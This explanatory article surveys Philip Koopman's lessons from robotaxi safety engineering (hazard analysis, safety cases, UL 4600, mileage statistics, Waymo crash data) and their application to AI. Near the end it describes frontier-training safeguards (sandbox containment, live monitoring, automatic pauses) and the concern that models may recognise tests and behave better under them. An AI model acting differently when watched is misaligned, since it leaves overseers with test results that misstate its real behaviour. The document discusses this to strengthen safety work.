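# Philip Koopman on what autonomous-vehicle safety engineering teaches about AI safety

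## Who Philip Koopman is and what his lessons cover

Philip Koopman is an engineer who works on the safety of embedded systems, the computers inside larger machines such as cars, pipelines and medical devices. He taught at Carnegie Mellon University until 2025 and is best known for his work on autonomous vehicles. In recent years that work has mostly been about robotaxis, which have no human driver on board but may get help from remote staff. Koopman argues that makers of any product that uses machine learning to act on the physical world can learn from what went right and wrong with robotaxis.

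Safety engineering developed for machines whose behaviour engineers specify in advance and whose operators can step in when something unforeseen happens. But much of a robotaxi's behaviour comes from training on examples, and there is no driver at the wheel to step in.

### Career and books

Koopman said on *514*, a November 2025 episode of the Embedded podcast, that he had worked on embedded systems since around 1980 and on self-driving car safety since the mid-1990s. According to ACM SIGAda's *Phil Koopman* (2016), a conference biography, he also served as a submarine officer in the US Navy, designed processors for Harris Semiconductor and worked as a system architect at United Technologies Research Center. He learned the value of checklists on the submarine, though he adds that they do not replace thinking. Before the first dive after leaving port, two people in turn checked the positions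 of hundreds of valves and openings, because one in the wrong position could kill the whole crew.

Koopman has done at least 200 design reviews, in which he looks for weaknesses in a product's engineering. They covered cars, natural-gas pipelines and power supplies, with a little aviation and medical equipment. So he has seen firsthand how ordinary computer-controlled products fail in several industries. His evidence on machine learning is narrower and comes largely from vehicles.

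His most influential work is probably UL 4600, a 2020 safety standard for autonomous vehicles that centres on a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. His Carnegie Mellon University faculty profile, *Philip Koopman*, credits him with originating it. *60 Seconds with … Prof. Philip Koopman*, from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), describes him more modestly as its "principal technical contributor". UL 4600 is an industry consensus standard, so neither description means that he wrote it alone.

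Two of Koopman's books are most relevant here. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) covers measuring and predicting the safety of autonomous vehicles, and he wrote it for regulators and engineers at self-driving companies. *Embodied AI Safety* (2025) is for a somewhat wider readership that includes insurers and journalists, and it requires no mathematics beyond averages. Koopman wrote it with one reader in mind, the technology reporter Junko Yoshida, who understands technical matters but did not train as an engineer. He retired from teaching in 2025. GBH's *Philip Koopman*, a short biography from the Boston broadcaster, now describes him as a consultant in embodied AI safety and embedded systems.

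### The working vocabulary

Embodied AI is machine-learning-based AI that acts on the physical world. Digital Futures' *Re-imagining Safety Engineering for Embodied AI Systems* (2025), the announcement of a Koopman talk, gives robotaxis, smart medical devices and household robots as examples. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, a two-part podcast from mid-2025, Koopman explained that by "embodied AI" he means embedded systems with AI in them, and that "embedded" now sounds old-fashioned.

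The other terms are older than machine learning. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that could lead to harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A mitigation is any measure, in software or outside it, that lowers a risk. Engineers list what can go wrong, estimate the risk of each item and put the most effort into the highest risks. The car industry calls this hazard and risk analysis. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

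Koopman gave Embedded an example that shows how the terms relate. Rental scooters have hurt riders by braking suddenly. He could not remember the exact cause, so he made one up in which the software stops a scooter when a payment fails, without checking whether the scooter is moving. The hazard is brakes that lock at speed. The risk depends on how often a payment fails mid-ride and how badly the fall injures the rider. One mitigation is a requirement that limits how hard the scooter may brake when moving. Another is a brake too weak to throw anyone, which needs no software. The safety case would set out why riders are acceptably safe with that brake and include the test results.

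The software in this example has no bug and meets every written requirement. It is dangerous because its developers left a requirement out. Koopman often returns to this point because many people equate safety with correct code. Testing against the written requirements would not have exposed the danger, since people don't test for requirements they haven't thought of.

He also counts more outcomes as harm than many engineers do. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) includes losses that involve no crash, such as the delay when a stalled robotaxi blocks a fire engine. His co-author, William Widen, is a law professor at the University of Miami.

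### What machine learning changes

The scooter company can fix its mistake in the usual way. An engineer writes the missing requirement, a programmer changes the code, and a tester checks the new behaviour against that requirement.

Most of what a machine-learning system does is not specified by any such sentence. To build a system that recognises pedestrians, engineers collect a large number of images, and people label which of them contain a pedestrian. A training algorithm then adjusts a mathematical model until its answers agree with the labels. Training is necessary because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in terms that a computer could apply. In 2016 Koopman told IEEE Spectrum, in *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, that "you don't know how to write the requirements". *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, a set of slides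 by Koopman and Wagner (2016), describes the requirements as "implicit in training data".

A tester can compare the model's answer for an image with a human label, but cannot easily learn why the model got it right. Koopman asked IEEE Spectrum's readers to imagine a team that trains a car to avoid people by having colleagues stand around in orange safety shirts. The model may have learned to recognise people by their arms and legs or by their orange shirts, and either way it will pass every test in which the people wear orange. By 2025 he had a real example. He told the Center for Auto Safety that some earlier perception systems did not recognise people in yellow as people, because their training had not included rain or construction sites, and therefore lacked yellow raincoats and vests.

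According to Koopman, when a model labels something a person, the label means only that the image statistically resembles training images that humans labelled as people. This works extremely well for familiar scenes. In unfamiliar ones, the model may give a confident answer with no sign that the scene is unlike its training data, whereas a human driver who cannot make sense of a scene will usually slow down.

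Autonomous vehicles also violate other assumptions of safety engineering. Safety engineers like software to do the same thing every time it runs, so that test results stay valid, but Koopman and Wagner warned that some autonomous-vehicle algorithms yield tests that nobody can repeat. Traditional standards also assume a defined environment and a person who decides when there is too much ice to fly or too much rain to drive. Without that person, the computer has to recognise its own limits, which learned models do badly.

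How much of this applies depends on the design. Some developers build a vehicle from separate learned components, one for perception and another for planning, and join them with ordinary code. If the car misreads a scene, an engineer can check what the perception component reported. A local rule, such as New York City's ban on turning right at a red light, can be a line of code. An end-to-end system turns camera images into steering and speed commands with little in between that a person can read, so engineers have to shape its behaviour by choosing its training data. Koopman considers that real engineering, but much less direct. Since about 2017, he has preferred a design that separates perception from planning.

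Others share his worry about machine learning. In the same IEEE Spectrum article, Matthieu Roy, a software dependability engineer at France's National Center for Scientific Research, said that nobody would put such an algorithm in an aircraft, because nobody could prove the system correct. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, from a 2024 seminar whose report Koopman co-edited, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues call it "widely accepted" that AI disrupts the methods of safety engineering.

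### Four areas of knowledge, and the law

Koopman says anyone building embodied AI needs a working grasp of safety engineering, security, machine learning and human factors. He expects them to know enough about each field to avoid a bad surprise, not to be experts in all four.

Safety engineering means deliberately finding hazards and reducing their risks. In Koopman's view, driving a prototype around to see what happens does not qualify. Engineers of life-critical systems avoid any single component whose failure could kill someone, often by duplicating parts, but duplicates can fail together. Koopman's example is the DC-10 airliner, which had three hydraulic lines for its control surfaces. On one flight, a badly secured cargo hatch opened and the sudden loss of pressure collapsed the cabin floor, which severed all three lines because they ran side by side. Engineers call this a common cause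 failure, and it is easy to miss on a diagram that shows three independent systems.

Security is on the list because an attacker can undo a safety measure. In embedded systems, Koopman cares less about secrecy, since information such as a car's turn signal isn't secret, than about integrity, which means nobody has tampered with the code. He imagines an attacker reading the safety case and looking for assumptions to break. For example, if the designers assumed that a supplier loads the correct program onto each chip, the attacker could bribe someone at the supplier.

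He wants teams to understand that machine learning's results are statistical, and that 99% accuracy, though impressive in most uses, is far too low for a life-critical function. His lessons on human factors cover how quickly people react and how long they can pay attention. Someone whose car has stopped by itself at a thousand red lights will not be ready to step in when it fails to stop at one.

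Koopman's 2025 book, *Embodied AI Safety*, also has a short chapter on negligence, the legal idea that a person must take reasonable care not to harm others, and he has written three law-journal papers with a law professor. He found that a large share of the people in his field knew nothing about the subject. In a conference talk with the same title as the book, he lists liability alongside the other four.

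In mid-2025 he went further, telling the Center for Auto Safety that many of the problems with robotaxis arose because teams were weak in one of the four areas. He gave no count and did not say which company was weak in which area, and the hosts did not press him. Some of his own stories fit the claim. He once rode in a robotaxi and later found that its red emergency button was just another input to the computer that drove the car, so a fault in that computer could have disabled the button too. That is a failure of basic safety engineering, though he has heard that the company fixed it. The story of the people in yellow fits a weakness in machine learning. A human factors example is the Waymo robotaxi that went through a red light in January 2024 after a remote worker wrongly told it that the light was green. The only security examples he gave Embedded were hypothetical attacks.

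Companies can also get safety wrong when their engineers know better. Christopher White, one of the podcast's hosts, described a medical laser whose emergency button also relied on software. He and an electrical engineer knew this was wrong and spent about six months persuading the company to connect the button to the power supply. Koopman told IEEE Spectrum in 2016 that deadlines and cost targets can lead companies to cut corners on safety. The four areas are also so broad that almost any failure can be made to fit them afterwards. The list works well for checking whether a team has a blind spot, but its explanation of why robotaxis went wrong is a well-informed expert's impression.

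### How far his statements reach

Most of what Koopman says in public is about vehicles. The fourteen press items featuring him on his Carnegie Mellon University profile all concern cars or trucks. His newsletter, *Autonomous System Safety*, is a little broader. Of the twelve posts he published there between mid-May and mid-July 2025, six dealt with autonomous vehicles, one pointed readers to the podcast on AI and car safety, and five formed a series on concerns about embodied AI.

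When Koopman writes about embodied AI in general, his evidence still tends to come from road vehicles. His February 2026 essay, *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, examines the position of remote robotaxi operators and calls it one example of a problem that most, if not all, safety-critical embodied AI will face. He argues that any useful system will sometimes face a situation it cannot handle and will then need help from a person, and that people make mistakes. The reasoning is plausible for a delivery robot or a medical device, but he has no record from those products comparable to the one from robotaxis. Koopman and Widen expected similar issues across many safety-critical systems, but said only that their definitions "might inform" work elsewhere. Koopman again drew his examples from robotaxis in a talk he prepared for the 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo, and he invited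 questions about other domains.

Chatbots get less of his attention. Two posts in the newsletter series cover harmful synthetic content and misinformation. In the Embedded interview, he argued that a chatbot produces text without regard to whether it is true, so "hallucination" is the wrong word for its errors. This was a claim about how chatbots generate text, not how often they are right. He advised users to ask a safety engineer's question: "What is my hazard and risk analysis for using the chatbot?" That means asking which errors would be harmful and whether the planned safeguard would catch them. A bored person checking the output is a poor safeguard. He was addressing people who use chatbots more than the companies that train the models.

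In the same interview, Koopman was asked whether he would live to see the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI outgrows human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. He replied, "I have no opinion on that," then joked that he had just retired, so time was running out, and guessed that he would not. He also said he would not see fully autonomous vehicles in his lifetime, because even Waymo's robotaxis rely on remote support. A search turned up little from him on superintelligence, frontier models (the most capable AI systems of the day) or alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. He may have addressed these topics somewhere, but they are not the focus of his published work.

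## Hazard analysis, safety cases and standards applied to machine learning

Koopman tells chatbot users to ask what their hazard and risk analysis is. Engineers already use this kind of analysis for cars and aircraft. Elecia White, co-host of the Embedded podcast, learned it from US aviation guidelines.

### From a list of hazards to a hazard log

A team lists the hazards and estimates their risks before it chooses any mitigation. The order matters because engineers are fond of particular mitigations. Many life-critical products run the same program on two processor cores and compare the answers to detect a hardware fault in one core. Koopman told Embedded that safety does not mean having two computers. A second core belongs in a product because someone identified a hazard that it addresses. It would not protect riders of his rental scooter, because the software lacks a requirement about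 braking at speed and both cores would issue the same command to lock the brakes.

The car industry rates hazards by severity, exposure (how often the dangerous situation comes up) and controllability (whether the driver could still prevent the harm). Koopman and Widen point out that controllability is a problem for a vehicle with no driver. Conventional carmakers can count on drivers to deal with some faults that a robotaxi developer has to mitigate another way.

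After reducing the risks, the team argues in a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also keeps a hazard log, a list of known hazards that it updates as it learns of new ones and carries over to the next project. For example, if a scooter's brakes lock at speed and throw the rider over the handlebars, the team logs that hazard so that later scooter teams know to consider it. Koopman accepts that the list will never be complete, and he is comfortable with improving it over time as long as it is fairly robust to begin with.

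### A worked example: a chatbot that answers questions about doses

To see how Koopman's questions for chatbot users work in practice, suppose a clinic offers parents a chatbot that tells them how much medicine to give a child.

The obvious hazard is a wrong dose. Koopman finds that chatbots often do well on subjects with plenty of written material and struggle with novelty, so an error is more likely for a rare medicine than for a common painkiller. A chatbot might also confuse units. A child who weighs 26 pounds weighs about 12 kilograms. If the correct dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram, the child should get about 120 milligrams, but a chatbot that reads the weight as 26 kilograms will recommend 260 milligrams. The chatbot might also cite a leaflet that does not exist, which makes a wrong answer more convincing. If it answers 100,000 questions a year and gets 99% of them right, 1,000 answers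 are wrong. Most of those may be harmless, but analysts have to identify the harmful ones.

If the clinic asks a nurse to approve every answer, the nurse gets bored after reading hundreds of correct ones and stops checking closely. Koopman also warns of anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to a given starting point. A nurse who sees "260 milligrams" first may judge whether it looks plausible instead of working out the dose.

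A stronger mitigation would keep the chatbot from determining the dose. Parents would enter the medicine and the child's age and weight in a form with fixed units, and a few lines of ordinary code would look up the dose in a table approved by a pharmacist. Like a scooter brake too weak to throw the rider, this works whether or not anyone is paying attention.

One remaining hazard is that the child may already have had a cold remedy with the same ingredient, and nobody told the developers to make the chatbot ask. In that case, every sentence in its answer is true but the child still gets an overdose, just as code with no defects can still be dangerous. In its safety case, the clinic would have to state which medicines and patients the case covers, and explain why the form, the table and the extra question make the remaining risk acceptable.

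### Why a lower average is not enough

The car industry's usual criterion for acceptable remaining risk is "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 26262, a 2018 standard on malfunctions in road vehicles, calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable by society's moral standards. In practice, according to Koopman and Widen, companies analyse each hazard separately, reduce its risk until it is no longer unreasonable, and then deem the vehicle safe. The standard does not explicitly require them to add up the risks or to look for harm from a vehicle that behaves as designed.

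A companion standard from 2022, ISO 21448, does cover missing requirements like the scooter's, but it is based on the assumption that developers can find enough of them before release. Koopman and Widen doubt that this is always possible on public roads, where there may be a great many hazards that are each very rare.

Robotaxi companies have tended to promote another criterion, positive risk balance, under which a system must cause less harm overall than the human activity it replaces. A 2017 report for the German transport ministry proposed this along with other restrictions, such as a ban on using personal characteristics to choose the victim of an unavoidable crash. Koopman and Widen complain that industry discussions usually cite this criterion and omit the other restrictions. They add that it is hard to establish a fair baseline for comparing human drivers with robotaxis.

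Even with a perfect baseline, total harm can fall while harm to one group rises. In an invented city, human drivers kill 100 people a year, 20 of them pedestrians. Robotaxis replace the drivers, and deaths fall to 80, including 30 pedestrians. The risk balance is positive because 20 fewer people die, but pedestrian deaths have risen by half while deaths among everyone else have fallen from 80 to 50. Koopman and Widen use a starker hypothetical, in which total deaths halve and pedestrian deaths double, and expect some of the people affected to find that outcome unacceptable.

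They therefore propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of safety constraints, which are limits that stakeholders place on risk or on some other aspect of the system. If one constraint says that pedestrian deaths must not rise, the robotaxis in the invented city fail, even if the total looks good. Absence of unreasonable risk and positive risk balance can both be constraints, but neither is sufficient alone.

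Constraints can also cover matters that are hard to express as a risk. One driving automation system was programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, which led to a safety recall in the United States. Koopman and Widen think people would object to a machine that breaks the law by design even if a study found that rolling stops prevent rear-end collisions and make traffic safer on balance. Other constraints replace an analysis that no company could complete. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, and a vehicle developer cannot model every effect of a blocked street on a city. The developer can instead require the vehicle to leave the travel lanes when a fire truck with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software calculates.

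Koopman and Widen acknowledge that constraints might reduce net safety. If the invented city bans its robotaxis until pedestrian deaths come down, 20 more people will die each year during the ban. Under the new definition, a company must work out who could suffer losses, but the definition does not settle whose limit prevails when two groups want incompatible things, and engineers have no special authority to decide that. Still, a company that reports only the total is also choosing between pedestrians and passengers without consulting the pedestrians.

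### What UL 4600 asks of a developer

UL 4600 requires a developer to write a safety case consisting of goals, arguments and evidence. One goal might be that the vehicle does not hit other vehicles. The developer has to explain how the design achieves this and supply evidence that the explanation is right.

UL 4600 offers long lists of prompts, which the law firm BLG (2020) sums up as the question "did you think of that". Some prompts are recommendations. For example, the standard highly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, which ISO 26262 does not explicitly require. Like Koopman's hazard log, the prompts pass experience between projects, but they also pass it between companies.

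According to BLG, UL 4600 sets no pass-or-fail criteria, road-testing benchmarks or acceptable level of risk, and it does not tell companies which technology to use. "We're standardizing the safety case," not the product, Koopman told Mobility Engineering in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. He compared it to a standard for infusion pumps, which helps manufacturers avoid overlooking known hazards. UL 4600's flexibility made sense in 2020, when the industry had not settled on a technology or a way to test it.

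The drawback of UL 4600 is that the developer has a large say in what counts as safe. A vehicle is safe under the standard if its remaining risk is acceptable, and the safety case defines what is acceptable, so two companies could both conform with quite different levels of risk. The standard's main protection against a weak argument is an independent assessor, who need not come from outside the company. In his *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman explains that the assessor mostly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, meaning that a reader can follow each claim to its evidence.

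Under UL 4600, each developer sets its own threshold. This is a problem for a regulator, who has to treat competing companies alike, and it makes it hard to guarantee that two assessors who read the same safety case will reach the same verdict. In May 2025, Koopman proposed in his newsletter turning UL 4600 into a regulatory standard, with the stated aim of making it "objective and repeatable".

Other industries are further behind. When White mentioned her work on aviation and medical products, Koopman replied that those areas had no safety standards for AI "that have teeth in them". An engineer there cannot be reassured by having followed a standard if it is immature or does not exist. He also said that some robotaxi companies do not follow the standards they have.

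### Looking for holes in the argument

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has the more basic objection that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. She thinks a safety analysis should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

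UL 4600 partly addresses this problem. Its prompts force developers to consider hazards they might prefer to ignore, and someone other than the author assesses the argument. The standard also requires developers to keep measuring safety after release and to correct the safety case when experience contradicts it, so they may not be able to hold on to a convenient assumption for long. But an audit of completeness and traceability can pass an argument that is well organized but wrong, and an assessor who works for the developer may also want the product to ship. None of these measures requires anyone to make a serious attempt to prove the safety case false.

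Koopman describes an attacker who reads the safety case looking for assumptions to break, which is closer to what Leveson wants. The defender can use the same steps of hazard analysis and mitigation and keep a log of known attacks, but has to include failures that someone causes on purpose. Some attacks target a mitigation directly, for instance by blocking a machine's emergency shutdown.

An attacker also makes risk estimates unreliable. Engineers may accept a hazard because it requires two unlikely faults at once, but that reasoning fails if someone can cause both. In the dose example, the clinic might assume that nobody will change the pharmacist's table. A safety engineer would ask how often the table gets corrupted by accident, while a security engineer would ask who has the password to edit it.

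Thinking like an attacker is useful even for a product that nobody wants to attack, because it gives someone the job of proving the safety case wrong. But Koopman presents it as a way to understand security, not as an answer to Leveson.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

A safety case assumes a stated use and environment. The clinic's chatbot has both, but the large language model it runs on has neither, because the same model may also write emails and debug software for anyone who asks.

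Koopman and Widen's definition of a safety case leaves out the words "in a given environment", but this addresses a different problem. An autonomous vehicle has only one job, driving, but no human driver to keep it within its limits. Its safety case must therefore cover what happens when a sudden downpour puts it outside them.

UL 4600 does not cover chatbots. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), describes itself as a general framework with light road vehicles as the example, and says that many of its prompts, the topics a safety case should address, will suit other autonomous systems. UL Standards & Engagement's *Intent and key principles* extends the scope to farming, mining and small drones, and says later standards are expected to adapt it to particular products. These applications all involve machines that move. A chatbot developer could borrow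 the structure of claims, arguments and evidence, but would need new prompts, and the existing prompts contain much of the experience behind the standard.

Several researchers have nevertheless proposed safety cases for frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes them from the safety frameworks that AI companies already publish. A framework is a policy for a whole organisation, whereas a safety case assesses the risks of one system. A developer could use a safety case to decide whether to release a model, and a regulator could use it to check compliance. According to the paper, developers would also benefit from spelling out their argument, since this tests their reasoning about risk.

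When a model has no stated use, developers can still argue that it is unable to cause a particular harm in any use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a template for making this argument about cyberattacks, with evidence from evaluations of what the model can do. This approach avoids listing every possible user, but it depends heavily on the evaluators, because developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. If a model fails a test, the testers may only have asked in the wrong way. The argument also no longer holds once a more capable model succeeds.

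Another common approach is to argue that an AI system is no worse than whatever people used before. Lee and colleagues explain that developers do this because many AI systems have no agreed right answer to test against. This is positive risk balance again, with the same weakness. A medical chatbot could give better advice than a web search on average but worse advice to parents of small children. Lee and colleagues add that often nobody certified the older system as safe, so a favorable comparison proves little.

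They also point out that the company responsible for a product may not control the model inside it. The clinic could finish its safety case on Monday, and the supplier could update the model on Tuesday. Lee and colleagues want developers to revise safety cases continually, using measurements from live systems. UL 4600 already requires something similar for vehicles. Their contrast between predictable traditional systems and unpredictable AI is fair for a nuclear plant, but robotaxis fall somewhere in between. Their behaviour is learned and the list of hazards is incomplete, but the task is clearly defined.

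OpenAI has adopted a narrower version of the idea. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says the company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company contains models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them while staff use them, and protects against misuse and misalignment after release.

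A training run is a better subject for a safety case than a general-purpose model in public use, because its environment is fairly well defined, even if the model's abilities are not. The run takes place on the company's own computers, and the model is supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off software environment. Under the September guidelines, the safety case should include arguments about three safeguards: training that discourages bad behaviour, containment in the sandbox, and live monitoring. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

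The guidelines also contain a better answer to Leveson than UL 4600 does. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that a second team member must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The team behind the training run must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. The company is also supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the argument.

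The person who writes the dissenting report and the reviewers with a veto all work for OpenAI, which has strong commercial reasons to keep training. The guidelines partly counter this by making safety part of leaders' performance reviews and by giving auditors enough access to check the argument. These measures go beyond UL 4600's minimum of an independent assessor, though OpenAI wrote the rules for itself and can change them.

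One hazard on OpenAI's list has no counterpart in Koopman's scooter or robotaxi examples. Bu reports that the company wants to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour accordingly. A robotaxi may fail on a street unlike its test track, but it does not drive more carefully because it detects that it is being tested. If a model behaves better under test, its good results are weak evidence of what it will do afterwards, and more tests of the same kind will not strengthen the safety case.

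## Testing, field experience and the claims made for AI

Koopman thinks testing cannot establish that cars are safe either, even though cars cannot detect that they are being tested. After a talk in June 2026, he said there was "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety" (James, 2026, *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*). One reason is that nobody thinks to test for a requirement that was left out, as the rental scooter illustrated. Another is that a fatal failure can be too rare to appear in any affordable test but still far too common for the public to accept.

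### How many miles a safety claim needs

Koopman told Embedded that life-critical uses have "six more nines to go" beyond machine learning's 99%. At 99%, or two nines, a system fails once in 100 tries. Each further nine makes failures ten times rarer, so eight nines, or 99.999999%, means one failure in 100 million tries. Koopman did not say whether he was counting images, decisions or miles. A car makes many decisions per mile, and most wrong decisions hurt nobody, so his figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

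Koopman told a US House subcommittee in July 2023 that average human drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). That figure includes drunk and distracted drivers, people without seat belts and old cars. He said the rate had worsened in the previous few years.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate the highest plausible failure rate when no failures have been observed. Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash on every mile. The probability that it drives N miles without one is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN is about 3. So after N miles with no fatal crash, an analyst can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N. By the same rule, a pedestrian detector that labels 300 images without a mistake probably has an error rate below 1 in 100. To support a claim of 1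 in 100 million, it would need 300 million images without a mistake.

By the same calculation, a robotaxi fleet needs 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it kills people no more often than Koopman's average driver. If the human rate is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet needs 250 million. A single fatal crash raises the 300 million to about 475 million. A company that wants to show its cars are twice as safe as people needs 600 million miles without a fatal crash.

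Companies have made claims based on far less testing. In slides for San Francisco's county transportation authority, Koopman (2023) listed "5 MILLION miles of testing" among the industry's overstated claims and replied that proving the vehicles save lives requires more than 100 million miles. Five million miles without a death rule out only fatality rates above about 60 per 100 million miles, which is 60 times the rate for human drivers.

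Engineers can find some hazards without waiting for a test vehicle to encounter them. UL 4600 has mentioned wildfires since its first edition in 2020. Yet Koopman recounts in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that a Waymo robotaxi carrying a passenger could not cope with a road closure caused by a grass fire near San Francisco. A police officer had to get in and move it.

### What should happen after an incident

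No hazard list is complete, so developers also need field feedback. They use incidents and near misses from real operation to correct the hazard list, the safety case and the product. If a robotaxi drives into floodwater, for example, the team adds the hazard to its list and looks for the false assumption in the safety case. The engineers may have assumed that the car would recognise deep water or call a remote assistant before entering it. They then fix the product, collect evidence that the fix works and check whether the same assumption led them to miss other hazards, such as wet concrete.

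In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Yoshida and Koopman want companies to do much of this in public by giving a specific cause, specific steps to prevent a repeat and a dashboard that tracks whether things are improving. Instead, they see a company announce a fix and then have a dozen similar incidents. In *Quick Fixes Aren't Working for AVs*, Koopman and Yoshida describe this pattern at Waymo, where the company says it has a solution, concedes further problems and ends up issuing a recall. A failed fix suggests that the engineers misunderstood the cause and that the safety case is still wrong.

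Even excellent field feedback would not be enough, because new edge cases, the situations a system was not properly trained for, keep appearing. Each is rare, but together they are too frequent to ignore. Yoshida and Koopman therefore want a robotaxi to recognize when it cannot handle a situation, get somewhere temporarily safe and call for help from someone able to resolve the problem. Recognizing such a situation is the hard part. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman calls over-confidence in unfamiliar situations the Achilles' heel of machine learning. Cars from two robotaxi companies have driven into freshly poured concrete despite the construction markings around it.

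### Why past miles lose their value

The rule of three assumes that the car, the roads and the traffic stay the same. Yoshida and Koopman point out that major software changes tend to invalidate miles a fleet has already driven. If a company drives 300 million miles over ten major releases, the current release may account for only 30 million of them. Successive releases have much in common, so discarding all the older miles would be too strict, but a company that includes them has to justify in its safety case how much those miles should count.

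New cities raise a similar problem. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reports that the gap between robotaxis and human drivers is widest in Phoenix. The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception. If results differ this much between sunny southern cities, they are weak evidence of how robotaxis would perform in a city with snow.

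Koopman also expects every tenfold increase in fleet size to turn new quirks into real problems. If a situation comes up once in ten million miles and each car drives 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of ten cars will encounter it about once in 20 years, so its developers may never hear of it. A thousand cars will encounter it five times a year, and a million cars 5,000 times.

The rate per mile is the same throughout this example, so fleet growth alone does not make a trip more dangerous. But a small fleet's clean record is little evidence of how the cars would handle that situation. Some failures also affect many cars at once. In a power blackout, robotaxis were stranded across a city because there were too few remote staff to help them. This was a common cause failure, like the one on Koopman's DC-10.

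### The case for Waymo, and Koopman's objections

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo's peer-reviewed research covers more than 220 million miles without a human driver. The research found that, compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September, Waymo put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

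The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, reached a similar conclusion from crashes in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The 68% figure is based on about 50 million Waymo miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo therefore had roughly 64 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 200, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

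Koopman published a guide to the limits of such claims in September 2026. Some of his objections are now much weaker, at least for Waymo.

Robotaxis often drive empty, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure, so its injury statistics improve even if its driving does not. City Journal, in an article defending Waymo, reports that the fleet drives empty 42% of the time. If the share of miles is the same and only people inside the robotaxi ever get hurt, which is the assumption least favorable to Waymo, empty driving would account for a 42% drop in injury crashes. The IIHS found a drop of 81%, which would still leave a reduction of about two-thirds on the miles with passengers. Empty seats also cannot explain why Waymo hits fewer pedestrians or has fewer crashes of every kind.

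Koopman also considers the human baselines weak, especially those that use data from the COVID years. But the estimate for human drivers would have to be more than five times too high to cancel the IIHS result for injury crashes. The baselines may also make human drivers look too safe, since about half of all their crashes, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported, according to the IIHS. Koopman would rather use a careful and competent driver as the comparison than an average one, and the published percentages do not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver in a modern car.

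Selective reporting is less of a worry than it was. US regulators have required companies to report crashes since 2021, and the IIHS sorted the reports itself, discarding about a quarter of the robotaxi crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were too minor for a police report. It still relied on mileage data that Waymo shares voluntarily. Other companies do not share theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman also warns that some people say "no fatal crashes" when they mean no fatal crashes that were the robotaxi's fault. The IIHS figures do not have this problem because they count Waymo's crashes regardless of fault.

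The remaining objections are harder to answer with crash statistics. Waymo's cars and the people who assist them produced its safety record together. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that autonomous-vehicle companies still rely on remote workers to help their cars through difficult situations. A passenger is equally safe whoever solves the problem, but this help matters for predictions, because a company that doubles its fleet without doubling its remote staff is running a different system from the one whose crashes were studied.

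Robotaxis can also pass risk to other people. If one brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and two cars behind it collide, it may drive on undamaged. If it delays a fire engine, people in a burning building may be harmed. Crash rates per robotaxi mile can miss both kinds of harm. A fair account would also have to include the harm human drivers cause. One reader commented on Koopman's essay that Koopman blames the technology for every robotaxi mishap but treats the drivers it replaces as neutral, although they cause plenty of disruption and damage that never shows up as deaths.

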